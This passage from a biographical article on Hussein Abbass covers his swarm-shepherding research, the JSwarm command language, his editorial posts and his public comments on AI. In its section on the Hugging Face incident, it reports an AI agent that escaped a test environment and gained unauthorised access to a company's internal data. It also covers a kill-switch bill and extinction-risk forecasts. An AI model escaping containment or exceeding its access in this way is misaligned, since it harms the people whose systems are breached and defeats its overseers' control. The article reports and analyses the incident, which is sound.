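In Strömbom's model, a flock counts as collected when every sheep is within r × N^(2/3) of its centre, where N is the number of sheep and r is the distance at which they begin to push apart. If r is 2 metres, that limit is 18 metres for 27 sheep and 32 metres for 64. If the flock is centred on (50, 50) and a stray is at (20, 20), the dog might go to (15, 15) and drive the stray towards the flock from there.

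One operator can guide many robots this way because the operator only has to give the dog a destination, not plan a route for each robot. The sheep do not need to know the goal or exchange messages, so they can be simple and cheap. But the dog has more to do as the flock grows, and if there is only one dog, its failure can stop the whole mission.

UNSW advertises that its shepherding technology can "scale arbitrarily to any size with minimum complexity", but the results in the 2019 review are less encouraging. In one simulation, Tsunoda, Sueoka and Osuka made the sheep flee at a slight angle instead of directly away from the dog. Once the standard deviation of this angle reached 8 degrees, the dog had difficulty guiding them. Most models give the dog the exact position of every sheep. When Tsunoda and colleagues gave it only the view from a simulated camera, a method taken from Strömbom's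 model mostly failed, while a dog that always targeted the sheep furthest from the goal succeeded every time.

Real robots can also break down, and the dog may keep trying to collect a broken one and never finish. Long and colleagues suggest that the program could ignore any robot that has not moved for some time. They found that most shepherding research relied on simulation, although a few groups had used hardware. In one early experiment, a robot guided another robot to its goal in 67% of trials. Later researchers used a quadrotor drone to turn flocks of egrets and loons away from protected airspace.

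### A drone and live sheep

Abbass's group also worked with real animals. Yaxley, Joiner and Abbass (2021), in *Drone approach parameters leading to lower stress sheep flocking and movement*, tested how twelve Dorper sheep reacted to an approaching drone. They varied the drone's height, speed, flight pattern and sound, and the size of the flock. Testing every combination would have taken 405 runs, so they tested 18 combinations three times each, for a total of 54 runs over two weeks in September 2019.

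Each flock had between three and seven sheep, and three of them wore heart-rate monitors. The drone started 200 metres away and approached either with only the noise of its motors or while playing a siren, a barking border collie, a motorbike or music. A run ended when the sheep grouped together and began to move away, or when the drone came within 20 metres. The researchers also stopped the run if a sheep's heart rate went above 200 beats per minute.

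The sheep reacted earlier when the drone played a sound. They noticed it at an average of 51 metres when only its motors were audible and at a median of 82 metres when it played any of the four sounds, with no significant rise in heart rate. They began to move away at a median of 33 metres without an added sound and 45 metres with one. Barking moved them at an average of 64 metres, compared with 36 for the siren. Their heart rates as they began to move away averaged 162 beats per minute in the first round of runs and 142 in the third. The researchers recommend a siren to alert the sheep and barking to move them, with the drone at a height of 10 metres.

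The evidence for a general effect of sound is more convincing than the evidence for particular settings. The difference between barking and the siren narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), and the regression models used to find the best settings were not significant. For moving the sheep, the best settings in the model were a height of 2 metres and a speed of 4 km/h, but the paper recommends 10 metres and 25 km/h. The 54 runs also reused the same twelve sheep in different flocks, so they provide weaker evidence than 54 independent runs would.

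It is also unclear how long the effect would last. The sheep began to move when the drone was a median of 34 metres away in the first round and 53 metres away in the third, which suggests that they had learned to respond to it. But in an earlier study that Long and colleagues describe, sheep kept 60 metres from a wheeled robot at first and only 10 metres after two more trials. The drone experiment did not test autonomous herding. The runs ended as soon as the flock began to move, and the researchers presented an autonomous drone as a future goal.

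### Machine education

A shepherding program can follow fixed rules or learn from experience. Learning the whole task at once is difficult because the sheep and the dog can be in so many positions. Abbass addresses this with machine education, which uses methods from human teaching to decide which skills to teach a machine, in what order, and how to assess them.

Gee and Abbass divided shepherding into collecting and driving. A person demonstrated each skill in a simulator, and a neural network learned from the recordings. Clayton and Abbass instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They designed separate rewards for each skill, which worked better than teaching shepherding as a single task. Nguyen and colleagues combined models of the two skills into a controller for a simulated drone that shepherds ground vehicles.

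Machine education overlaps with curriculum learning, an established method in which a program trains on easier material first, but places more emphasis on how to break up a skill and assess the parts. It needs someone to design the course and, in some versions, to demonstrate the skills. Long and colleagues acknowledge that experts' time is expensive and that swarm guidance is too new to have recognised experts. One response was Cyber-Shepherd, a phone game with 15 levels that Wade and Abbass designed to collect demonstrations from players.

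Abbass and others have also proposed using shepherding to supervise AI systems. A "Watchdog AI" would monitor a group of other AI systems and correct them when necessary. They specified what such a program should do but did not demonstrate one.

### JSwarm

A person and a robot sheepdog also need a way to communicate. In *JSwarm* (2022), Abbass and Petraki, with Robert Hunjet of the Defence Science and Technology Group, proposed a command language modelled on Jingulu, the language of the Jingili people of Australia's Northern Territory. They took their account of Jingulu from a grammar by the linguist Rob Pensalfini.

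Jingulu has only three primary verbs, which correspond to "do", "go" and "come". Speakers attach one of them to a root that carries the more specific meaning, so "looking at" someone is literally "see-do". This suits a swarm whose agents are always attracted to something, repelled by something or staying put. In JSwarm, "come" stands for attraction, "go" for repulsion and "do" for no movement. One of the paper's example commands is:

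`Dog1.Come((x = 40,y = 40).0.30).Collecting(NULL.0.20).Sheep5`

Under this command, the first dog sets off immediately, reaches the point (40, 40) within 30 seconds and spends 20 seconds collecting sheep number five. A program can translate the command directly into movements, and movements back into similar sentences for the operator. Ordinary English would be easier to write, but its ambiguity could lead the robot to do the wrong thing.

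The paper sets out the grammar and works through one simulated herding task. It includes no experiment with robots or human operators, and Abbass and his co-authors leave human studies to future work. They suggest, only as an illustration, that the language could also help doctors direct swarms of tiny robots against cancer.

The worked example also appears to contain a mistake. The flock is centred on (50, 50), and the dog drives it towards (100, 100) from (75, 75). Under the driving rule, the dog should be on the other side of the flock. The mistake is easy to see, which is an argument for a readable log.

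JSwarm's resemblance to Jingulu is limited in some respects. The authors suggest that free word order could make JSwarm robust, because a message would keep its meaning if its words arrived in a different order. But Jingulu can mark the subject with a suffix and JSwarm cannot, so swapping "Dog1" and "Sheep5" in the command above would change its meaning to the sheep collecting the dog.

### Defence links and recent work

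Defence agencies have supported this research with money and staff. The US Office of Naval Research Global funded JSwarm and the 2021 transparency paper under one grant, and Scholz, Reid and Hunjet all worked for Australia's defence science agency. Long and colleagues list combat manoeuvres, searches for intruders and mine collection among the uses of shepherding that researchers have studied or proposed, but their review does not describe any armed force using the method in operations.

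Abbass has continued to publish on the subject, with *Thinking Swarms* and papers on swarm teaching and the future of swarm systems in 2025, and a paper on shepherding robots among obstacles in 2026. The basic rule for collecting and driving assumes open ground, so obstacles are an important test. Researchers are also changing how they model the sheep. *Shepherding UAV Swarm with Action Prediction Based on Movement Constraints* (2026) proposes a controller for small drones that predicts their actions from the physical limits on their movement. The paper also cautions that a simple strategy designed for one model of a swarm may not work on others.

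## Professional offices, public statements on AI and present position

Most of Abbass's research since 2014 has been on trusted autonomy and swarms, but his best-known honour is for earlier work. The IEEE made him a Fellow from January 2020 "for contributions to evolutionary learning and optimization". This wording comes from a list by the IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society, not from Abbass himself. The IEEE can give this grade to at most one in a thousand of its voting members each year. A specialist society assesses each nomination, and his was assessed by the Computational Intelligence Society, which covers neural networks, fuzzy systems and evolutionary computation. The citation fits his work on Pareto differential evolution and evolved neural networks in the early 2000s, and does not mention air traffic or swarms.

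### Society and government posts

Abbass chaired the Computational Intelligence Society's world congress in Brisbane in 2012, founded its Canberra chapter in 2015, and was its vice-president for technical activities from 2016 to 2019. On his website, he gives the same years, 2016 to 2019, for his national presidency of the Australian Society for Operations Research, although sources differ on when he took over. He became a fellow of the Australian Computer Society in 2008 and of Britain's Operational Research Society in 2011.

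From 2013 to 2015 Abbass sat on the Australian Research Council's College of Experts, which assesses applications for public research grants. He was deputy chair of its panel for mathematics and information sciences in 2014 and chair in 2015. He also advised the defence science agency on trusted autonomy in 2015, and belonged to the Australian Computer Society's national committee on AI ethics in 2019 and 2020. His own website is the source for these posts.

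### IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence

Abbass was the founding editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* from 2020 to 2024. The IEEE already had separate journals for neural networks, fuzzy systems and evolutionary computation, and the new one was to cover all of AI. In a 2020 interview with *IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine*, he said that in five years it should be the "go-to journal" for the public as well as for technical readers. Towards that aim, each paper carries a short "impact statement", separate from the abstract, on why the work matters.

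Abbass said authors should use mathematics to help people understand a topic, not to obscure it. He said they should also state their assumptions openly and explain when their algorithm will work and when it won't, because no algorithm is best on all classes of problems. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a version of this in 1997, showing that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

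Abbass also used the journal's editorials to discuss the field as a whole. UNSW's *Professor Hussein Abbass* page lists one from 2021 titled "What is Artificial Intelligence?" and one from 2023 on interdisciplinary research, with machine education as the example. In 2024 he and five co-authors published "From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) to Understandable Artificial Intelligence (uAI)". Explainable AI methods give reasons for a system's output, but people may not understand those reasons. For example, a bank's program could explain a refused loan with an accurate list of forty weighted factors that makes no sense to the applicant. His last editorial of that year, "Future Directions in Artificial Intelligence Research", appeared in the December issue as his term ended.

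### Citizenship for a robot

In October 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot with a woman's face, built by Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong. Abbass objected in an article for The Conversation, arguing that making a robot a citizen means declaring trust in a technology that is not yet trustworthy, since nobody has a reliable way to ensure that such machines will always behave ethically.

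The first of his three more specific concerns was identity. A state grants citizenship to a unique individual, and border controls can recognise a person by face, iris and fingerprint. A barcode or network address would identify Sophia's hardware. But Abbass thinks of identity as a combination of biology, cognition and everything a person has lived through, and he could not see where a robot fits.

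His next concern was legal rights. He asked whether the robot or the manufacturer would be making the choice if Sophia could vote. He also asked whether a police officer who saw Sophia and a woman under attack, and could protect only one, would be right to choose Sophia because a robot on wheels cannot defend itself. His last concern was social. Robots that could copy themselves might claim citizenship for the copies, outnumber the human population and vote to change the law.

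The question about voting is the best of these. If a company controls how its robots vote, it gains a vote with every robot it builds, and people could lose control of their laws even if the robots had no aims of their own. But the question was far from Sophia's actual case, since Saudi Arabia holds no national elections and many of Sophia's public remarks were scripted. The idea that citizenship is a declaration of trust is also doubtful, because most people become citizens at birth, when nobody can tell how trustworthy they will be. Adults who apply for citizenship are perhaps the closer comparison, since states check the character of many of them.

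### Machines that sound human

In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a program that phoned businesses to make bookings and said "um" and "mm-hmm" like a person. Abbass thought it was "a cool technology" and did not want to spend his own time ringing restaurants. But he argued that Duplex should identify itself as a machine, so that people could decide whether to carry on talking to it. In his view, using a human name to win someone's trust would be deception.

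He was also concerned about the people whose voices Google collected to train the system. He thought they should give explicit consent to both the collection and the intended use. He could imagine a similar assistant saving lives by calling an ambulance after a car crash. He thought it should also be able to refuse its owner's request to make an inappropriate call.

Google announced within days that Duplex would identify itself. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 similarly requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies have a reason to resist such rules. In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues reported that purchases fell by almost 80% when a sales chatbot disclosed at the start of a call that it was a machine. The size of the fall supports Abbass's case because it suggests that many customers would have decided differently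 had they known.

### "Wisely concerned" in 2020

When asked about the risks of AI in the 2020 interview, Abbass said that people should be "wisely concerned" so that they can understand and reduce the risks, but not alarmed or so averse to risk that they miss the benefits. It saddened him to see people put their energy into scaring others away from AI. He preferred to teach students to design ethical systems, and expected the gain from this to far exceed the risks.

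He also said AI had so much momentum that it was "inconceivable" to think anyone should or could try to stop it. This combines two claims that need different evidence. An industry's growth may show that stopping it would be hard, but it has no bearing on whether anyone should try.

### Australia's Office of AI

On 15 July 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an Office of AI within the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. According to the department's *Office of AI* page, the office will coordinate the design and legislation of a national AI standard. The standard is to include energy and water requirements for large data centres and strong copyright protection for Australian creators.

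Abbass warmly welcomed the announcement in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a collection of researchers' comments on it. He agreed that data centres are essential for data-driven systems such as large language models, but said that some kinds of AI don't depend on them. He wanted standards to cover the whole supply chain, of which data centres are only one part. He said Australia should not export its coal and buy it back processed unless evidence supports that decision, by which he meant that the country needs its own computing, algorithms and trained people. He warned against underestimating the risks and asked for "balanced" regulation, but did not say which rules would achieve that.

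Other researchers in the collection disagreed about how much a country has to build for itself. Anton van den Hengel of Adelaide University argued that "Setting the terms of someone else's technology isn't sovereignty, it's tenancy." Daniel Angus of Queensland University of Technology replied, in effect, that companies routinely adapt to Australia's laws even though the country does not make every product sold there. Angus is right as long as the supplier wants Australian customers and its product works, but a law helps much less when the product fails or the supplier withdraws it. Abbass took up such a case the following week.

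### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an AI agent escaped the test environment during an OpenAI security test and gained unauthorised access to internal data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Abbass called this "an early warning" in *OpenAI's models autonomously hacked a tech startup* (2026). Hacking is common, he wrote, but this agent had acted without human input, and OpenAI had not understood its own models well enough to predict or contain what happened. He concluded that the threat is "real and here" and urged all AI companies to strengthen their guardrails.

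Hugging Face tried to use outside AI services to investigate, but guardrails that stop the leading models from helping attackers can also stop them from helping defenders. It turned instead to GLM5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.AI had released only in June. Abbass said this showed "the value of being different". He argued that countries that do not develop AI models still have time to design some, and that these could help when the most advanced models fail or attack.

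Like the case for committees of neural networks, which he studied with Bob McKay, the argument holds only if the models make different mistakes. A national model trained on much the same text with much the same methods might well fail in the same places as the American ones. The incident is also better evidence for access to a range of models than for building one in every country, since Hugging Face solved its problem with a foreign model that anyone could download. Attackers can also get a model with fewer restrictions as easily as defenders can.

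This makes the two recommendations harder to combine than the article suggests. Stronger guardrails on every model would have left Hugging Face with fewer tools. Developers could avoid this by giving vetted defenders more freedom than ordinary users, but someone would have to vet them before an attack began.

Other experts doubted that the incident was such a turning point. Christopher Whyte, a cyber conflict researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, wrote in a commentary for the VCU Wilder School that the testers had deliberately reduced the models' guardrails, which made the test "a special circumstance". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, Oliver Buckley of Loughborough University said that the model had treated the internet as another obstacle between it and its goal, and had not "gone rogue" in the science-fiction sense. In PBS's *What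 Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, called the story of machines gone rogue a distraction from the real problem.

Whyte's point is relevant to how released products will behave, because they have their guardrails on. It is less reassuring about the companies themselves. Developers have to test models with reduced guardrails to find out what they can do, and test environments exist to contain models in that state. The incident is therefore stronger evidence about containment than about the restrictions built into models. Abbass uses "guardrails" for both, which makes his main recommendation less precise than it could be.

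Two members of the US Congress responded within days. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), published by Representative Ted Lieu's office, describes their AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. UNSW lists Abbass's piece "AI Kill Switch Act - Responsible by Action" among his recent public opinions.

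### Forecasts of doom

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, then wrote that he and his colleagues believed AI could kill all humans, and put the risk at more than 10% over the next decade. The news agency AFP asked Abbass about such figures for a report that many outlets carried, including Geo News (*Doomsday tech*, 2026). He called them "absolutely unscientific". He said the situation was "still controllable", but that governments should regulate AI and take an "agile" approach as its development speeds up.

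Abbass has spent years working on risks that nobody can observe directly, so his objection deserves some attention. Estimates of mid-air collision risk at least rest on measurements and a formula that others can check. Nobody has an equivalent for human extinction, so Hubinger's 10% reflects how worried one well-informed person is.

Such a statement can still be useful, because a government would reasonably treat an insider's figure of 10% differently from one in a million, even if neither was calculated. The lack of a scientific estimate doesn't mean the danger is small. "Still controllable" is also a judgement not based on measurement, and Abbass gave AFP no test for when it would stop being true.

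His objection also does not answer the argument of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave AFP no percentage. Russell argued that people are in a poor position to foresee what a much more intelligent system could do to them, just as chimpanzees could not list the ways humans might wipe them out. He stressed that this fear concerns future systems, and that human misuse is the greater risk for the next year or two. He and Abbass may therefore have similar views on current AI.

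Abbass and Russell differ more on what governments should do. Russell wants a licensing regime like those for aviation and medicine, and fears that governments may not create one until there is a disaster on the scale of Chornobyl. Abbass's word "agile" could describe such a regime if the regulator updated its requirements often, or it could mean light rules introduced after each problem. Under licensing, developers must prove safety before release, and it is unclear from Abbass's remark whether he would require this.

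### Whether the July and September statements agree

When Abbass wrote in July that "the threat is real and here", he was discussing cyberattacks by AI agents, one of which had just happened. He used the phrase "still controllable" in September, when AFP was asking about the end of humanity. The two statements are mostly about different things, and a danger can be both urgent and manageable. The September remarks are also close to what he said in 2020, when he wanted people to be concerned without being alarmed.

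One sentence in the July article is harder to reconcile with the confidence Abbass expressed two months later. He wrote that more sophisticated threats will exploit the security layers designed for human attackers, "regardless of how sophisticated our designs are". Taken literally, this means that better security of the present kind will fail. He could reply that defences designed for AI attackers would work where the old ones do not. That is plausible, and it would explain why he wants new guardrails and more varied models. But his case for control then depends on people building those defences, which do not yet exist, before the next serious attack.

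### Present position

Abbass is a professor in UNSW Canberra's School of Systems and Computing. Older pages list him in the School of Engineering and Information Technology, which still appears in the postal address on his current university profile. He has been a senior associate editor of *ACM Computing Surveys* since 2022 and a member of the editorial board of *Proceedings of the IEEE* since 2025.

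From February to September 2026 he was a visiting professor at the Air Traffic Management Research Institute of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. He had worked on the same subject with Eurocontrol, but his recent publications are mostly about swarms and computer security. A 2026 chapter with two co-authors presents SwarmChat, which uses a large language model to help people communicate with groups of robots. Since 2025 he has also published several papers with Wasswa and Lynar on detecting botnets, networks of hijacked devices that attackers control remotely. Attackers keep changing their methods, so detectors trained on old network traffic gradually become less accurate, and the three researchers are working on ways to prevent this.
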